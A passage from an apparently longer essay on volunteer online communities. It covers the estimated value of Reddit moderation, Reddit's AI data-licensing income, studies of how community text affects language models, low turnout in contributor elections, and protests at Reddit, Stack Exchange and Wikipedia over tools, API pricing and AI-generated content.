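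Some volunteers have sued on their own behalf. In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a coding tool trained on public code that included theirs. They complained mainly that Copilot reproduced open-source code without the credit and licence notices its authors required. By 2024 the judge had dismissed most of their claims, including those about missing notices, and the programmers appealed. He let them continue with the claim that the companies had broken the open-source licences. These licences let anyone use the code for free, so the programmers could argue mainly that the companies owed them credit.

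## What the volunteer work is worth to hosts and AI developers

Lawsuits over training data are mostly about permission and credit, so they give little idea of what volunteers' work is worth. The best estimate covers only moderation on Reddit. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li and colleagues used moderators' private logs to estimate how long they spend moderating and what it would cost to hire other people to do it.

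### Timing the moderators

The logs came from 126 forums and covered 142 days on average. Moderators of 84 of these forums were already publishing their logs through a bot. Li and colleagues also wrote to the moderators of 400 randomly chosen forums. Moderators of 36 agreed to take part, and some of them added six more forums they ran. Excluding actions by bots, the logs contained over 800,000 actions by about 900 people.

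A log records when a moderator finished an action but not when they began it. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the time an action took as the gap since the moderator's previous action, if that gap was 60 seconds or less. If it was longer, they assumed the moderator had been doing something else and used that person's median time for the same kind of action.

Suppose a moderator removes a comment at 9:00:00, bans its author at 9:00:40 and approves a post at 9:15. The ban counts as 40 seconds. The removal and the approval each count as the moderator's usual time, even if she spent ten minutes reading the thread before approving the post.

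The busiest tenth of moderators did 68% of the work, each spending between three and 40 minutes a day. The median moderator spent ten seconds a day.

To extend these results to all of Reddit, Li and colleagues counted moderators as active if they had posted at least one public comment with the badge that marks official moderator statements. In the sample, the 378 people who met this test had performed 97% of the actions. Across Reddit, 21,522 moderators met it in 2020. Li and colleagues then used a regression to predict each person's daily moderating time from public information, such as how many badged comments they posted and how busy their forum was. The predictions added up to 466 hours a day, or about 78 seconds per moderator. As a check, Li and colleagues weighted the sampled moderators to resemble the whole group, which gave a range of 359 to 611 hours a day.

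The wage figure came from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, where content moderators in the United States charged a median of $20 an hour.

466 hours × 365 days × $20 = $3.4 million a year

This was about 3% of Reddit's 2019 revenue of $120 million, or $158 a year for each active moderator. The estimate depends heavily on the wage used. The same hours would cost $1 million at $6 an hour, the median rate for freelancers in the Philippines, and $4.4 million at the American mean of $26 an hour.

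### Why the true figure is higher

Li and colleagues present 466 hours as a minimum. The figure omits unlogged messages and discussions, private forums, and the time moderators spend programming bots.

*All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022), a companion paper on the same forums, found that bots performed 73% of all logged actions. Volunteers write or configure many of these bots. A moderator who spends a weekend configuring one to catch a new kind of spam may save other people hundreds of hours, but that weekend adds almost nothing to the estimate.

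The companion paper also shows that an outsider who counted only deleted comments would miss much of the moderators' work. Human moderators in the 126 forums approved about 2,180 posts and comments a day and removed about 2,300. Ordinary users can't find any record of an approval, although it may take as much thought as a removal.

Recruitment notices are another reason to think the total is too low. Pringle (2026) reports in *Reddit's share price has taken a battering this year* that forums looking for new moderators often ask for about three hours a day. If only 1% of the 21,522 active moderators worked that much, they would put in 646 hours a day, more than the estimate for all moderators combined. Forums that advertise are probably short of help, and a moderator may be on call for three hours without working throughout. Even so, three hours is far more than the estimated average of 78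 seconds a day.

The sample may also lean towards forums with less moderation. Many of the 84 that published their logs covered niche subjects, and some were communities strongly opposed to censorship, so their moderators may have removed less than usual.

### Replacement cost and the value of the result

The $3.4 million is a replacement cost, or what Reddit would have to pay other people to do the logged actions. It doesn't measure how much those actions are worth to Reddit or its users. Someone hired on Upwork could delete spam from AskHistorians, but probably couldn't tell whether an answer about medieval taxation was sound. If historians stopped writing there as a result, Reddit would lose far more than the moderators' hypothetical wages.

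Wikipedia's estimated replacement cost is far below its estimated benefit to users. Jonathan Band and Jonathan Gerafi (2013) put the cost of replacing it at about $6.6 billion, a one-time cost apart from updates. Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis (2019) asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free online services. The median answer for Wikipedia was about $150 a year, from which the researchers estimated a benefit of $42 billion a year in the United States alone. People may not answer such questions accurately, but even if they overstated the benefit several times over, it would still exceed the replacement cost.

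A wage may also be the wrong comparison. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, told Pringle that moderators would like to earn money but would probably refuse to become paid staff, because they value their independence. Reddit has an interest in believing this, but the AOL volunteers also cared a lot about control over their work. A moderator who turned down $20 an hour to stay independent would value that independence more than the wage.

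### What Reddit earns from its contributors

Reddit's revenue has grown substantially since the moderator study, reaching about $3.09 billion over four quarters by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Moderators' hours would have to have grown 26-fold for their work, valued at the same wage, to still be worth 3% of revenue.

The table combines the annual figures in the revenue note of Reddit's annual report (Reddit, 2026) with the third-quarter results that Rijo took from the company's letter to shareholders.

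| | Advertising | Other revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $789 million | $15 million |
| 2024 | $1,185 million | $115 million |
| 2025 | $2,062 million | $140 million |
| July to September 2026 | $847 million | $48 million |

Reddit doesn't report data licensing revenue separately. It counts it under "other revenue", which also includes premium subscriptions, according to PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3*. Other revenue rose by almost $100 million in 2024, the year Reddit announced deals with Google and OpenAI. If the rest of the category had stayed at its 2023 level, licensing would have brought in about $125 million in 2025.

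Reddit's annual report supports a figure of that size. At the end of 2025, the company expected $118.9 million in 2026 from contracts lasting more than a year, mainly for content licensing. Spread evenly, that is almost $30 million a quarter, so licensing probably makes up most of the $48 million. The contracts already signed were worth only $24.8 million for 2027, which suggests the main deals expire by early that year.

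Less is known about the individual deals. Before its stock market listing, Reddit told investors that licensing contracts it had signed in January 2024 were worth $203 million over two to three years. That total excludes the OpenAI deal, which came in May. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) puts the Google and OpenAI deals together at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* repeats the press's figure of $60 million a year for the Google deal alone, and reports that Reddit might give up the money to stop Google from using Reddit's discussions to answer people's questions.

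Investors care more about these contracts than the contracts' share of revenue would suggest. Reddit's shares fell by 21% on July 31, 2026, the day after it reported its results without announcing a new contract. It was the steepest one-day drop since the company's listing. Analysts were also worried about user growth, so the missing deal may not explain the whole fall.

Still, Reddit earns almost 18 times as much from advertising as from everything else. Contributors help the company mainly by giving people a reason to come back and see the ads. Wong told Pringle that users spend about five minutes a day on Reddit in their first year and 40 in their fifth. Some of this increase occurs because people who don't like the site leave before their fifth year, but those who stay are reading and answering other volunteers. A contributor who received a fair share of only the licensing income would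 still get no share of the advertising income, which is about 95% of what Reddit earns.

### Two ways to divide $48 million

Suppose Reddit gave its entire other revenue for the third quarter of 2026 to its users. With 130.3 million people using the site on an average day, an equal split would come to

$48,000,000 ÷ 130,300,000 = $0.37 each

Each person would get even less, because far more people visit over three months than on any one day. Dividing Reddit's entire net income for the quarter, $283.3 million, among its daily users would also give each only $2.17.

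Now suppose Reddit paid only moderators, in proportion to their hours. At 466 hours a day over the quarter's 92 days, the rate would be

$48,000,000 ÷ (466 × 92) = about $1,120 an hour

This calculation mixes hours from 2020 with income from 2026. It shows only how much the answer depends on who counts as a contributor, not what a moderator deserves.

| Who gets the money | Payment for the quarter |
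|---|---|
| Every daily user, equally | $0.37 |
| A moderator who works ten seconds a day, the median in the sample | about $290 |
| A moderator who works 40 minutes a day, the most in the sample | about $68,700 |

Both methods are unfair to writers. The first gives the same amount to someone who glances at a page from a search result and someone who has answered questions for ten years. The second gives writers nothing, although AI developers are paying for what they wrote. Paying both groups would mean comparing different kinds of work, which is as hard for a company as for a cooperative.

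### What a model loses without a community's text

Reddit's licensing income shows what AI developers have agreed to pay, but not how much the text improves their models. The most direct test is to train a model twice, once with the text and once without. This is very expensive for a large model, so researchers generally use small ones.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a public corpus called the Pile, leaving out one category of text at a time. Varied web pages and books were the most useful categories.

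*DataComp-LM* (2024), by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, added a bundle of curated sources, including Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, to several collections of web pages. The bundle improved models trained on loosely filtered pages but slightly worsened those trained on the most carefully filtered ones. A developer with a good filter may therefore gain little from a separate copy of Wikipedia.

Volunteers' work was still in the model. Scraped collections contain pages from Wikipedia and pages by people who used it. Volunteers had also helped to make the filter, which learned to recognise good text partly from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects in simple terms. When a filter learned from Wikipedia articles instead, it selected worse training text. As with GPT-2, Reddit's users helped a developer to decide which of other people's pages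 to keep. A test that only removed Reddit's posts from the corpus would miss that contribution.

More recent work also suggests that developers can do without many individual sources. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. The models showed almost no difference in general knowledge. In biomedical research, however, leaving out the major publishers made the models worse.

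The Common Pile is a text corpus that leaves out Reddit's posts. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well overall as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained partly on unlicensed text. The Common Pile models did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, such as guessing how an ordinary activity continues. Hobby forums may be a good source of that kind of knowledge, but the corpora differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the missing Reddit posts.

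All these models are far smaller than the ones Google and OpenAI sell, and the tests report averages over many questions, which can hide a serious loss on a narrow subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers then retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions, and it did worse on those questions.

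Removing the only good page about a small river from the training data might leave a model unable to answer questions about it, whereas removing one of 10,000 pages about Napoleon would make no noticeable difference. Volunteers write a lot about small rivers, old boilers and discontinued software, so their text may matter most for questions that general benchmarks rarely include.

Forum answers can also be valuable in small numbers. Developers fine-tune a language model by giving it a short extra round of training, often to make it answer questions helpfully. For *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples, 750 of them from Stack Exchange, Reddit and wikiHow, a site of volunteer-written instructions. In a side experiment, models fine-tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored an average of 3.83 out of 6, compared with 3.33 for those fine-tuned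 on unfiltered answers. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no further improvement. The filtering relied partly on volunteers' votes, so voting helped improve the models in a way that adding more answers did not.

### Average value, marginal value and price

Someone who wants to pay contributors has to decide whether to measure the average or marginal value of their contributions. Average value is the total value of a model or website divided by the number of contributions. Marginal value is what would be lost if one contribution were removed and the rest kept. The experiments that remove a source measure its marginal value, which can be close to zero even when the sources together are indispensable.

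In each of two hypothetical cases, two groups together produce something worth $100 million. In the first, the groups are forums that discuss the same subjects, and a model trained on either one alone would be worth $90 million. In the second, one group writes a forum's posts and the other moderates it, and the forum would be worthless if either group were missing.

| | Two similar forums | Writers and moderators |
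|---|---|---|
| Value with both groups | $100 million | $100 million |
| Value with only one | $90 million | $0 |
| Average value per group | $50 million | $50 million |
| Marginal value of each group | $10 million | $100 million |

If a developer paid each of the similar forums its marginal value, the forums would get a total of $20 million for something worth $100 million. Paying writers and moderators this way would cost $200 million, twice what their combined work is worth, because the whole $100 million depends on each group. Showing that either group is essential therefore doesn't settle how to divide the money.

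The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a compromise in 1953. It adds the groups in every possible order, records how much each one increases the value when it joins, and takes the average. In the case of the similar forums, whichever comes first adds $90 million and whichever comes second adds $10 million, so each gets

(90 + 10) ÷ 2 = $50 million

Writers and moderators also get $50 million each, because whichever group joins second adds all the value. The payments always add up to the total. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou adapted the method to training data in 2019. Calculating the payments exactly is impractical for language models, because it requires a separate model for every combination of sources. With 20 sources, there are over a million combinations, so researchers have to approximate.

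Shapley's method proposes a fair division, but nobody has to follow it. A market price depends instead on what each side could do without a deal. An AI developer can look for similar text elsewhere, or scrape the site and risk a lawsuit. Reddit can refuse access, which is partly why it earns more from licensing than Wikimedia Enterprise does. The price of a Reddit licence also covers things that experiments with old text don't measure, such as quick delivery of new posts and protection from a Reddit lawsuit.

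Reddit may seek more than money in its next deals with AI developers. The Straits Times reports that Reddit's executives want chatbots that use its discussions to name it as the source and send readers to the site. Fewer people now reach Reddit through search engines, so those readers could be worth more to it than a higher fee.

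## What contributors do with a vote, and what they win without one

Reddit can hold out for a better deal with Google because it can refuse access to its text. Contributors can also put pressure on a host, by voting where the host lets them or by protesting and stopping work. Most who can vote don't, and protests have mostly won things the host could easily give.

### Who turns up to vote

An editor generally needs at least 300 edits in total and 20 in a recent six-month period to vote for the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees. Almost all eligible voters are therefore active editors, yet fewer than one in eleven voted in 2022.

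| Election | Votes cast | Eligible voters | Turnout | What voters decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap Foundation board, 2024 | 740 | 1,971 | 37.5% | Who joins the board |
| Open Source Stack Exchange moderators, 2019 | 79 | 467 | 16.9% | Who moderates the site |
| Archive of Our Own's parent organisation, 2025 | 2,197 | 15,138 | 14.5% | Who joins the board |
| Stack Overflow moderators, 2011 | 4,970 | 43,778 | 11.4% | Who moderates the site |
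| Wikimedia trustees, 2022 | 5,957 | 67,574 | 8.8% | Whom to recommend to the board |

These percentages depend heavily on who is eligible. In OpenStreetMap, only people who have chosen to join its foundation can vote. About 50,000 people edit the map in a typical month, and if they could all vote, 740 ballots would be a turnout of 1.5%.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2024/Minutes* (2024) records that 122 people were told by email that they could not vote in the OpenStreetMap election, some of them wrongly. Eligible members who complained got a ballot, but others may have believed the email. Another 23 people submitted empty ballots. Seventeen votes decided the 2017 election, so mistakes on this scale could change a result.

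Stack Exchange's elections choose moderators for individual sites and don't affect who runs the company. Staff ran 72 of these elections in two years, across a network of 182 sites. Turnout has sometimes been high on small sites. In figures that thomas-mcdonald (2011) posted on GitHub, 44% of eligible users voted on the mathematics site, compared with 8% on Server Fault, a much larger site for system administrators.

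Many of the people who don't vote in Stack Exchange elections may no longer use the site. *Community Moderator Elections*, the election record of Stack Exchange's open-source site, shows that 162 of the 467 eligible users visited during the 2019 election, and about half of those visitors voted.

More worryingly, voting has fallen at the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the parent of Archive of Our Own. OTW received 4,247 ballots in 2023 and 3,415 in 2024, according to OTW (2024). In 2025 it received 2,197, although OTW (2025) reported slightly more eligible voters than the year before. One member blamed spam filters for hiding the organisation's emails.

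Nobody voted in OTW's 2026 board election because only three candidates ran for four seats (OTW, *Candidates Announcement*, 2026), so the right to elect the board gave members no say in who joined it. Lute reported in August that all three had become directors (*Posts by Lute*, 2026).

Turnout can also change quickly for ordinary reasons. An analysis of Wikimedia's voting records, *thoughts on the reduced turnout in the 2022 wmf board elections* (2022), found that 36% of eligible Catalan editors voted in 2021, when a volunteer was urging people to take part. A year later, without that campaign, 14% did. The number of candidates also fell from 19 to six. Editors from five large Wikipedias that had a candidate in 2021, including the Spanish and Italian ones, together cast 399 fewer votes in 2022. The analysis describes its explanations as partly "educated guessing", but Catalan editors probably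 didn't lose interest in Wikipedia's future within a year.

The Signpost (2024) published an opinion piece complaining that 42% of the voters in 2022 came from the English and German Wikipedias. Judging by the turnout records, those two communities also had about 43% of the eligible voters. They dominate the elections because they have so many active editors, rather than because their editors are keener to vote, so a campaign to raise turnout everywhere would not reduce their dominance.

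### Whether a few people take over

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic organisations fall under the control of their leaders as they grow. He based this "iron law of oligarchy" mainly on Germany's Social Democratic Party. Early research on Wikipedia was more hopeful. Piotr Konieczny (2009) traced how editors developed the policy requiring sources for claims, and concluded that easy communication and open discussion were keeping a small group from taking control.

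Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill (2014) tested Michels's law on a much larger scale in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* They used the editing histories of 683 wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom) to study what changed as each wiki gained contributors. They measured how likely a wiki was to appoint a new administrator, how much administrators edited pages about the wiki's rules and how it was run, and how often they undid edits by experienced contributors who weren't administrators.

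The results fitted Michels's law on all three measures. As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the editing on pages about how the wiki worked, and more often reversed the work of experienced contributors. The reversals are the strongest evidence, because experienced contributors are rarely vandals.

A more charitable explanation for some of this is that a popular video game wiki has more pages to keep consistent than an obscure one, and its administrators may reverse more edits because there are more mistakes. The wikis were also a poor test of elections, because Wikia's software gave each founder an administrator's powers and many of the wikis probably never held a vote on who else should have them. Shaw and Hill's study shows what tends to happen to groups that start under one person's control, so it supports Schneider's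 account of implicit feudalism at least as well as it supports Michels.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Nathan TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018) examined 740 Wikia wikis and found, as earlier researchers had on the English Wikipedia, that newcomers had more of their edits rejected and the written rules became harder to change as wikis aged. Emke Rijshouwer, Justus Uitermark and Willem de Koster are less pessimistic in *Wikipedia: a self-organizing bureaucracy*. They argue that Wikipedia's extensive rules grew out of many editors' attempts to solve practical problems, and that editors have kept challenging those rules.

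*One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reports that the English Wikipedia had an average of 543 active administrators in 2017 and about 421 in early October 2024. Under the usual procedure, a candidate faces a week of public questioning and public votes, which many people find unpleasant. Only 14 people tried in the first nine months or so of 2024. When the editors then tested elections with a secret ballot, 35 people ran at once. The editors liked the idea enough to hold more of these elections, and Oltrepier and colleagues listed another round for December 2025. The decline in administrators was at least partly the result of a bad procedure, which ordinary editors had the power to change.

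### An election with no power behind it

Like Wikimedia, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, has held advisory elections. It had done so for fourteen years when it decided not to hold one in spring 2026.

In the previous year's election, OSI left three candidates out of the count because they hadn't signed its board agreement. Two of them, Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana, had campaigned together for OSI to withdraw its new definition of open-source AI. A voter started a poll on OSI's forum, *Was your vote for the 2025 board election included*, on the premise that anyone who had supported those three had lost their vote. In *Poll*, a reply to an earlier version of the complaint, the forum's management wrote that candidates who hadn't signed were ineligible and that voters should ask them why they had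 run. The board was more contrite in its April minutes (OSI, 2025), accepting that the election "did not go fully as expected" and that OSI should check candidates' eligibility before voting starts.

OSI (2026) gave broader reasons for the pause than that problem. It has no voting members in the legal sense. Its board had always filled the seats itself, usually by following the vote, but many people understandably thought they were taking part in an ordinary election. OSI wrote that the process had caused confusion, extra work and a loss of trust, and had become "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". It also wanted to settle the matter before a new executive director arrived. A working group was to recommend a new method by September 2026, and its work was to include studying other non-profits whose boards appoint their own members.

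The complaint about a small group has some basis. A forum member's tally in *OSI's board of directors in 2025* shows 158 individual votes in 2024, when OSI had about 5,000 members, though the membership figure probably includes people who had no vote. But the board could also have made its process honest by making the vote binding. It had created the confusion by calling an opinion poll an election. Voters had power only because the board usually followed their advice, so the board could end the elections without asking them.

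### Indifference, contentment or a vote that doesn't count

Defenders of a host's control can cite low turnout as a sign that contributors don't care who runs the site, or are happy with those who do. People who want contributors to have more power can reply that few people vote because the result isn't binding.

The number of eligible voters seems to affect turnout more than whether the vote is binding. Turnout is a little higher at OTW and a lot higher at OpenStreetMap, where votes bind, than at Wikimedia, where they don't. The Open Source Geospatial Foundation, which supports free mapping software, had only 468 voting members in 2025, and about 60% of them (285) voted (OSGeo, 2025). Amnesty International USA's *AIUSA 2026 Board of Directors Election Results* (2026) records 2,601 web ballots from 215,322 eligible members, or 1.2%. Those members elect the directors who run the organisation,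 and their low turnout is probably not a sign of indifference to human rights.

Political scientists have a simple model of why big elections attract few voters. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968) wrote the reward for voting as

R = pB − C + D

where p is the chance that one vote decides the result, B is how much the voter would gain from winning, C is the cost of voting, and D is the satisfaction of having done one's duty.

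Suppose electing the right trustee is worth $1,000 to an editor, who has a one in 5,000 chance of deciding the election. The expected benefit of voting is then 20 cents, or 16 cents if the board appoints the winner only 80% of the time. Reading a dozen candidates' statements takes an hour or more, so neither amount would persuade anyone to vote, and those who do must act mainly from duty or interest. Making the vote binding would add only four cents, too little to motivate them, though it might strengthen their sense of duty.

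It is just as hard to tell from the results whether voters were content. A few months after the Wikimedia board rejected the Movement Charter, voters re-elected Victoria Doronina and Lorenzo Losa, the two trustees most closely associated with the rejection. Bri and colleagues quote an editor who noted that many people had predicted a backlash. Their re-election is some evidence that the rejection hadn't angered most voters. But there were four seats and voters ranked the candidates, so a candidate needed only about a fifth of the votes to win, and both trustees could have been re-elected even if more than half of the voters had wanted them gone.

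Low turnout is therefore weak evidence about whether contributors want a vote. They may ignore it for years and need it badly when something goes wrong. OTW's members used their votes this way in 2015, to bring down an unpopular board. But this only works if people stand for election when they are needed, and fewer than four people stood in 2026.

### Reddit goes dark

Most contributors have no vote, so they protest. They have good reason to do so without leaving. In Li's 2019 survey, the most common difficulty for people protesting against technology companies was losing touch with others, which a community avoids by stopping work together. The Reddit protests differed from a data strike because the moderators withheld access to their forums.

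On July 2, 2015, Reddit dismissed Victoria Taylor, an employee who helped celebrities and other guests answer questions on a forum called IAmA. The company hadn't warned the forum's moderators, who had guests booked and nobody to help them, so they closed the forum to the public. Moderators of other forums closed theirs too. Some were sorry for Taylor, but many had been asking for better tools for years and were tired of getting no answer.

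In *Going Dark* (2016), J. Nathan Matias studied which Reddit forums joined the protest. He interviewed moderators and tested their explanations on data from 52,735 active forums. Only 2,278 of these, about 4%, had taken part, but large forums were more likely to join, so millions of readers noticed. Forums also joined more often if their moderators were active elsewhere on Reddit, especially in forums where moderators discuss moderating. A moderator who knew nobody outside a small forum was less likely to hear of the protest in time, or to care about it.

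Most forums reopened within a day or two, after the company promised to do better. Chief executive Ellen Pao apologised on July 6, admitted that Reddit had broken earlier promises to moderators, and put an employee in charge of relations with them. More than 200,000 people signed a petition for her removal, and she resigned that week, though she said the reason was a disagreement with the board about growth. Reddit improved its tools over the following years, but Taylor didn't get her job back, and moderators got no formal role in the company's decisions.

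The protest of June 2023 was larger, and its demands would have cost Reddit more. Reddit had announced that it would charge for its API, partly because AI developers were getting its users' text for free. The prices also applied to mobile apps. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year, and he had around a month to prepare. Protesters wanted lower prices and more time. They also worried about blind users who relied on outside apps because Reddit's own app worked badly with screen readers.

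More than 8,000 forums closed on June 12, most of them for 48 hours. Steve Huffman, who had replaced Pao, told his staff in a memo that the protest would pass like earlier ones. When some moderators kept their forums closed, the company warned that it would replace them. Many forums reopened but kept protesting in other ways. The forum for pictures allowed only photos of the comedian John Oliver, and several others labelled themselves as adult, which prevented Reddit from showing ads there. Reddit removed some of the moderators responsible.

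Huffman also compared moderators to a landed gentry and suggested that members should be able to vote them out. His description of who holds power in a forum is close to Schneider's. But his idea would have made only the moderators answer to members, while he kept control of the company.

Reddit exempted some non-commercial apps for disabled users and kept access free for most moderation bots. But it did not change the prices, and Apollo closed at the end of June. Waltenberger and colleagues found little harm to the site as a whole.

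In September 2024 Reddit took away moderators' main means of protest by requiring them to get the company's permission before making a public forum private or changing whether it counts as adult. Small and very new forums get permission automatically, and moderators can still stop new posts for up to seven days, for example during a flood of abuse. Reddit said it made the change because people had used the old settings to "break the platform". In 2025 it announced that nobody could moderate more than five forums with over 100,000 weekly visitors. It presented the limit as a way to make communities more distinct, but the limit will also reduce the number of moderators with ties to many large forums. If Matias is right about how the 2015 protest spread, the next one will be harder to organise.

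### The strike at Stack Exchange

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of the chatbot's release in late 2022. The answers were quick to produce and looked competent, but were often wrong. Moderators across Stack Exchange's sites deleted such answers and suspended people who posted many of them.

At the end of May 2023, the company told moderators to stop doing this in nearly all cases. It had concluded that AI-text detectors flagged too many innocent people, and that suspensions were driving away real users. Both worries were reasonable. The moderators replied that they relied on much more than detectors, including signs such as a user suddenly posting ten long answers in an hour. They also complained that the company's private instructions were stricter than its published ones.

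On June 5 they went on strike. More than 100 moderators and over a thousand other users signed an open letter. The strikers stopped handling reported posts, and volunteers switched off a bot that caught much of the spam. During the strike, users discovered that the company had quietly stopped publishing its regular download of all the sites' public text. The strikers added this to their complaints, and the company resumed the downloads within days.

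The strikers chose representatives, who negotiated with staff until early August. Moderators regained the power to remove AI-written answers, based on signs of AI use that they had agreed on with the company. The company also promised to keep the downloads available and to consult moderators before it changed important policies.

Two years later, part of the settlement was still working. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Moderator Election* (2025), the candidate NotTheDr01ds describes belonging to a working group, set up after the strike negotiations, that develops better ways to recognise AI answers. This candidate had collected more than 15,000 suspect posts and reported over 3,500 of them. But the strike hadn't restored everyone's enthusiasm. One official question to candidates was why anybody would want to be a moderator when so many had left because they disagreed with the site's direction.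 The promise about downloads has also lost some of its value since 2024, when the company attached its condition about AI training.

### Deleted answers

In May 2024, Stack Overflow announced a deal under which OpenAI would use Stack Overflow's API to improve its models and would credit the site in ChatGPT. Some contributors didn't want their answers used this way and began deleting them or replacing them with complaints. The protesters had no letter, representatives or agreed demand.

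Stack Overflow keeps every earlier version of an answer, so anyone with the right permissions can restore a deleted or edited answer almost at once. Under the site's rules, deleting a useful answer counts as vandalism, which volunteer moderators are supposed to reverse. Some of the people who had been on strike a year earlier may therefore have helped defeat this protest. The answers were restored, several protesters lost access to their accounts for a week, and the deal went ahead.

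Nobody knows how many people joined the protest, but the number may not have mattered much, because they were trying to take back work they had already licensed to the company permanently. The strikers had instead refused to do any more moderation, which the company could not restore from a backup.

### Wikipedia's AI summaries

In early June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation told editors of the English Wikipedia about a two-week experiment. A tenth of mobile readers would be able to open a short summary at the top of some articles. An AI model from the company Cohere would write the summaries in simpler language than the articles, and a label would warn readers that nobody had checked them.

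The foundation's aim was sensible because many Wikipedia articles on medicine or mathematics are too difficult for most readers. But editors were appalled. One wrote "Yuck". Others argued that a single bad summary at the top of an article could damage the reputation for accuracy they had built over two decades, and that they would be unable to correct it as they could the rest of the page.

Within days the foundation paused the experiment. It said it should have handled the announcement better and had no plans to bring summaries to Wikipedia without involving editors. No one had gone on strike, and only dozens of the site's active editors, a tiny share, had objected. The foundation had no formal duty to consult them first, but it gave them everything they asked for.

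### Why some protests worked

| Protest | Who took part | Main demand | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 2015 | 2,278 forums | Better tools and communication | An apology and, eventually, better tools |
| Reddit, 2023 | Over 8,000 forums | Cheaper access for apps | A few exemptions, then limits on closing forums |
| Stack Exchange, 2023 | Over 100 moderators, plus other users | Power to remove AI answers | Moderators regained it |
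| Stack Overflow, 2024 | Individuals, number unknown | Keep their answers out of the OpenAI deal | None |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | Dozens of editors | Stop the AI summaries | The foundation halted the trial |

The largest protest won much less than the smallest. None of the protesters had a binding vote on the issue they were protesting, so formal rights can't directly explain why some succeeded.

Elections may have helped contributors indirectly. Stack Exchange's users elect most of their moderators, who could fairly claim to represent other users and were used to making decisions as a group. Wikipedia's editors also have established ways to discuss a proposal and show how much opposition it faces. On Reddit, by contrast, a forum's moderators usually owe their position to its founder, so Huffman could present himself as the defender of ordinary members, some of whom were indeed angry that they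 couldn't read their favourite forums.

Being hard to replace is a better explanation, though it depends on what the host has to replace. Reddit would struggle to find thousands of people to moderate well for free, but its immediate problem in 2023 was that the forums were closed, and it could solve that by appointing anyone willing to open them. Stack Exchange couldn't end its problem so quickly, because someone had to read the reported posts every day, and the backlog grew for as long as the strike lasted. A blackout causes more damage on its first day than a moderator strike, but the host can reverse it more easily.

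The explanation that best fits all five protests is how much the organization would lose by giving in. Reddit's API prices and Stack Overflow's deal with OpenAI both concerned money, and both companies refused to give in. Reddit was preparing for a stock market listing and wanted to show investors that its text was worth paying for. Better tools for moderators took some programmers' time. Stack Exchange lost little by letting its moderators delete AI answers, and Wikimedia gave up only an experiment.

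Owners also need contributors' goodwill, but this seems to give contributors influence mainly when money isn't at stake. Reddit needed its volunteers in 2023 as much as in 2015, but it judged, correctly so far, that most would keep working. Wikimedia has less to gain from defying its editors, because it has no shareholders and relies on their work to attract public donations.

Even a non-profit doesn't always grant an easy demand quickly, as an older dispute shows. In 2014 editors of the German Wikipedia voted against having a new image viewer switched on by default, and an administrator used the site's own code to disable it. The foundation responded with a new kind of page protection that locked the administrators out. Turning the viewer off would have taken almost no effort, but the foundation kept the lock for more than a year before removing it under pressure from editors. Its memory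 of that dispute may be one reason it gave way so fast in 2025.

Five protests on three networks are too few to separate these explanations. The moderators at Stack Exchange were elected, were hard to replace and made a request that was easy to grant, so it is unclear which of these explains their success. A better test would include elected moderators who demanded a share of licensing income, or unelected moderators who made a similarly easy request and failed. Such requests probably fail often, but nobody outside the site hears about them. Hosts must also sometimes drop a plan because they expect a protest, which would mean contributors have more power than any list of protests can show.

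## How AI is changing the communities, and who decides the response

Contributors have some power over a host because it needs them to keep writing. AI could weaken that power by drawing away their readers.

Researchers worry about a feedback loop in which a model learns from a community's text and then answers questions that people would otherwise have brought to the community. Fewer people visit, fewer become contributors, and the community writes less, which leaves less new text for later models. A milder version existed before chatbots. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) cites earlier work on a "paradox of re-use", in which Google's information boxes use facts from Wikipedia and so save people a visit to the site.

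The loop should work fastest on question-and-answer sites, where asking a question is a contribution. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT never posts the question, so nobody posts an answer either. Visits and contributions are less closely linked on an encyclopedia. Suppose a site has a million visitors, and 900,000 of them want a quick fact. One in 100,000 of those becomes an editor, compared with one in 1,000 of the other visitors, so the site gains 109 editors. If a chatbot takes away half of the quick visits, traffic falls by 45% but the number of new editors falls by only about 4%.

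### The questions programmers stopped asking

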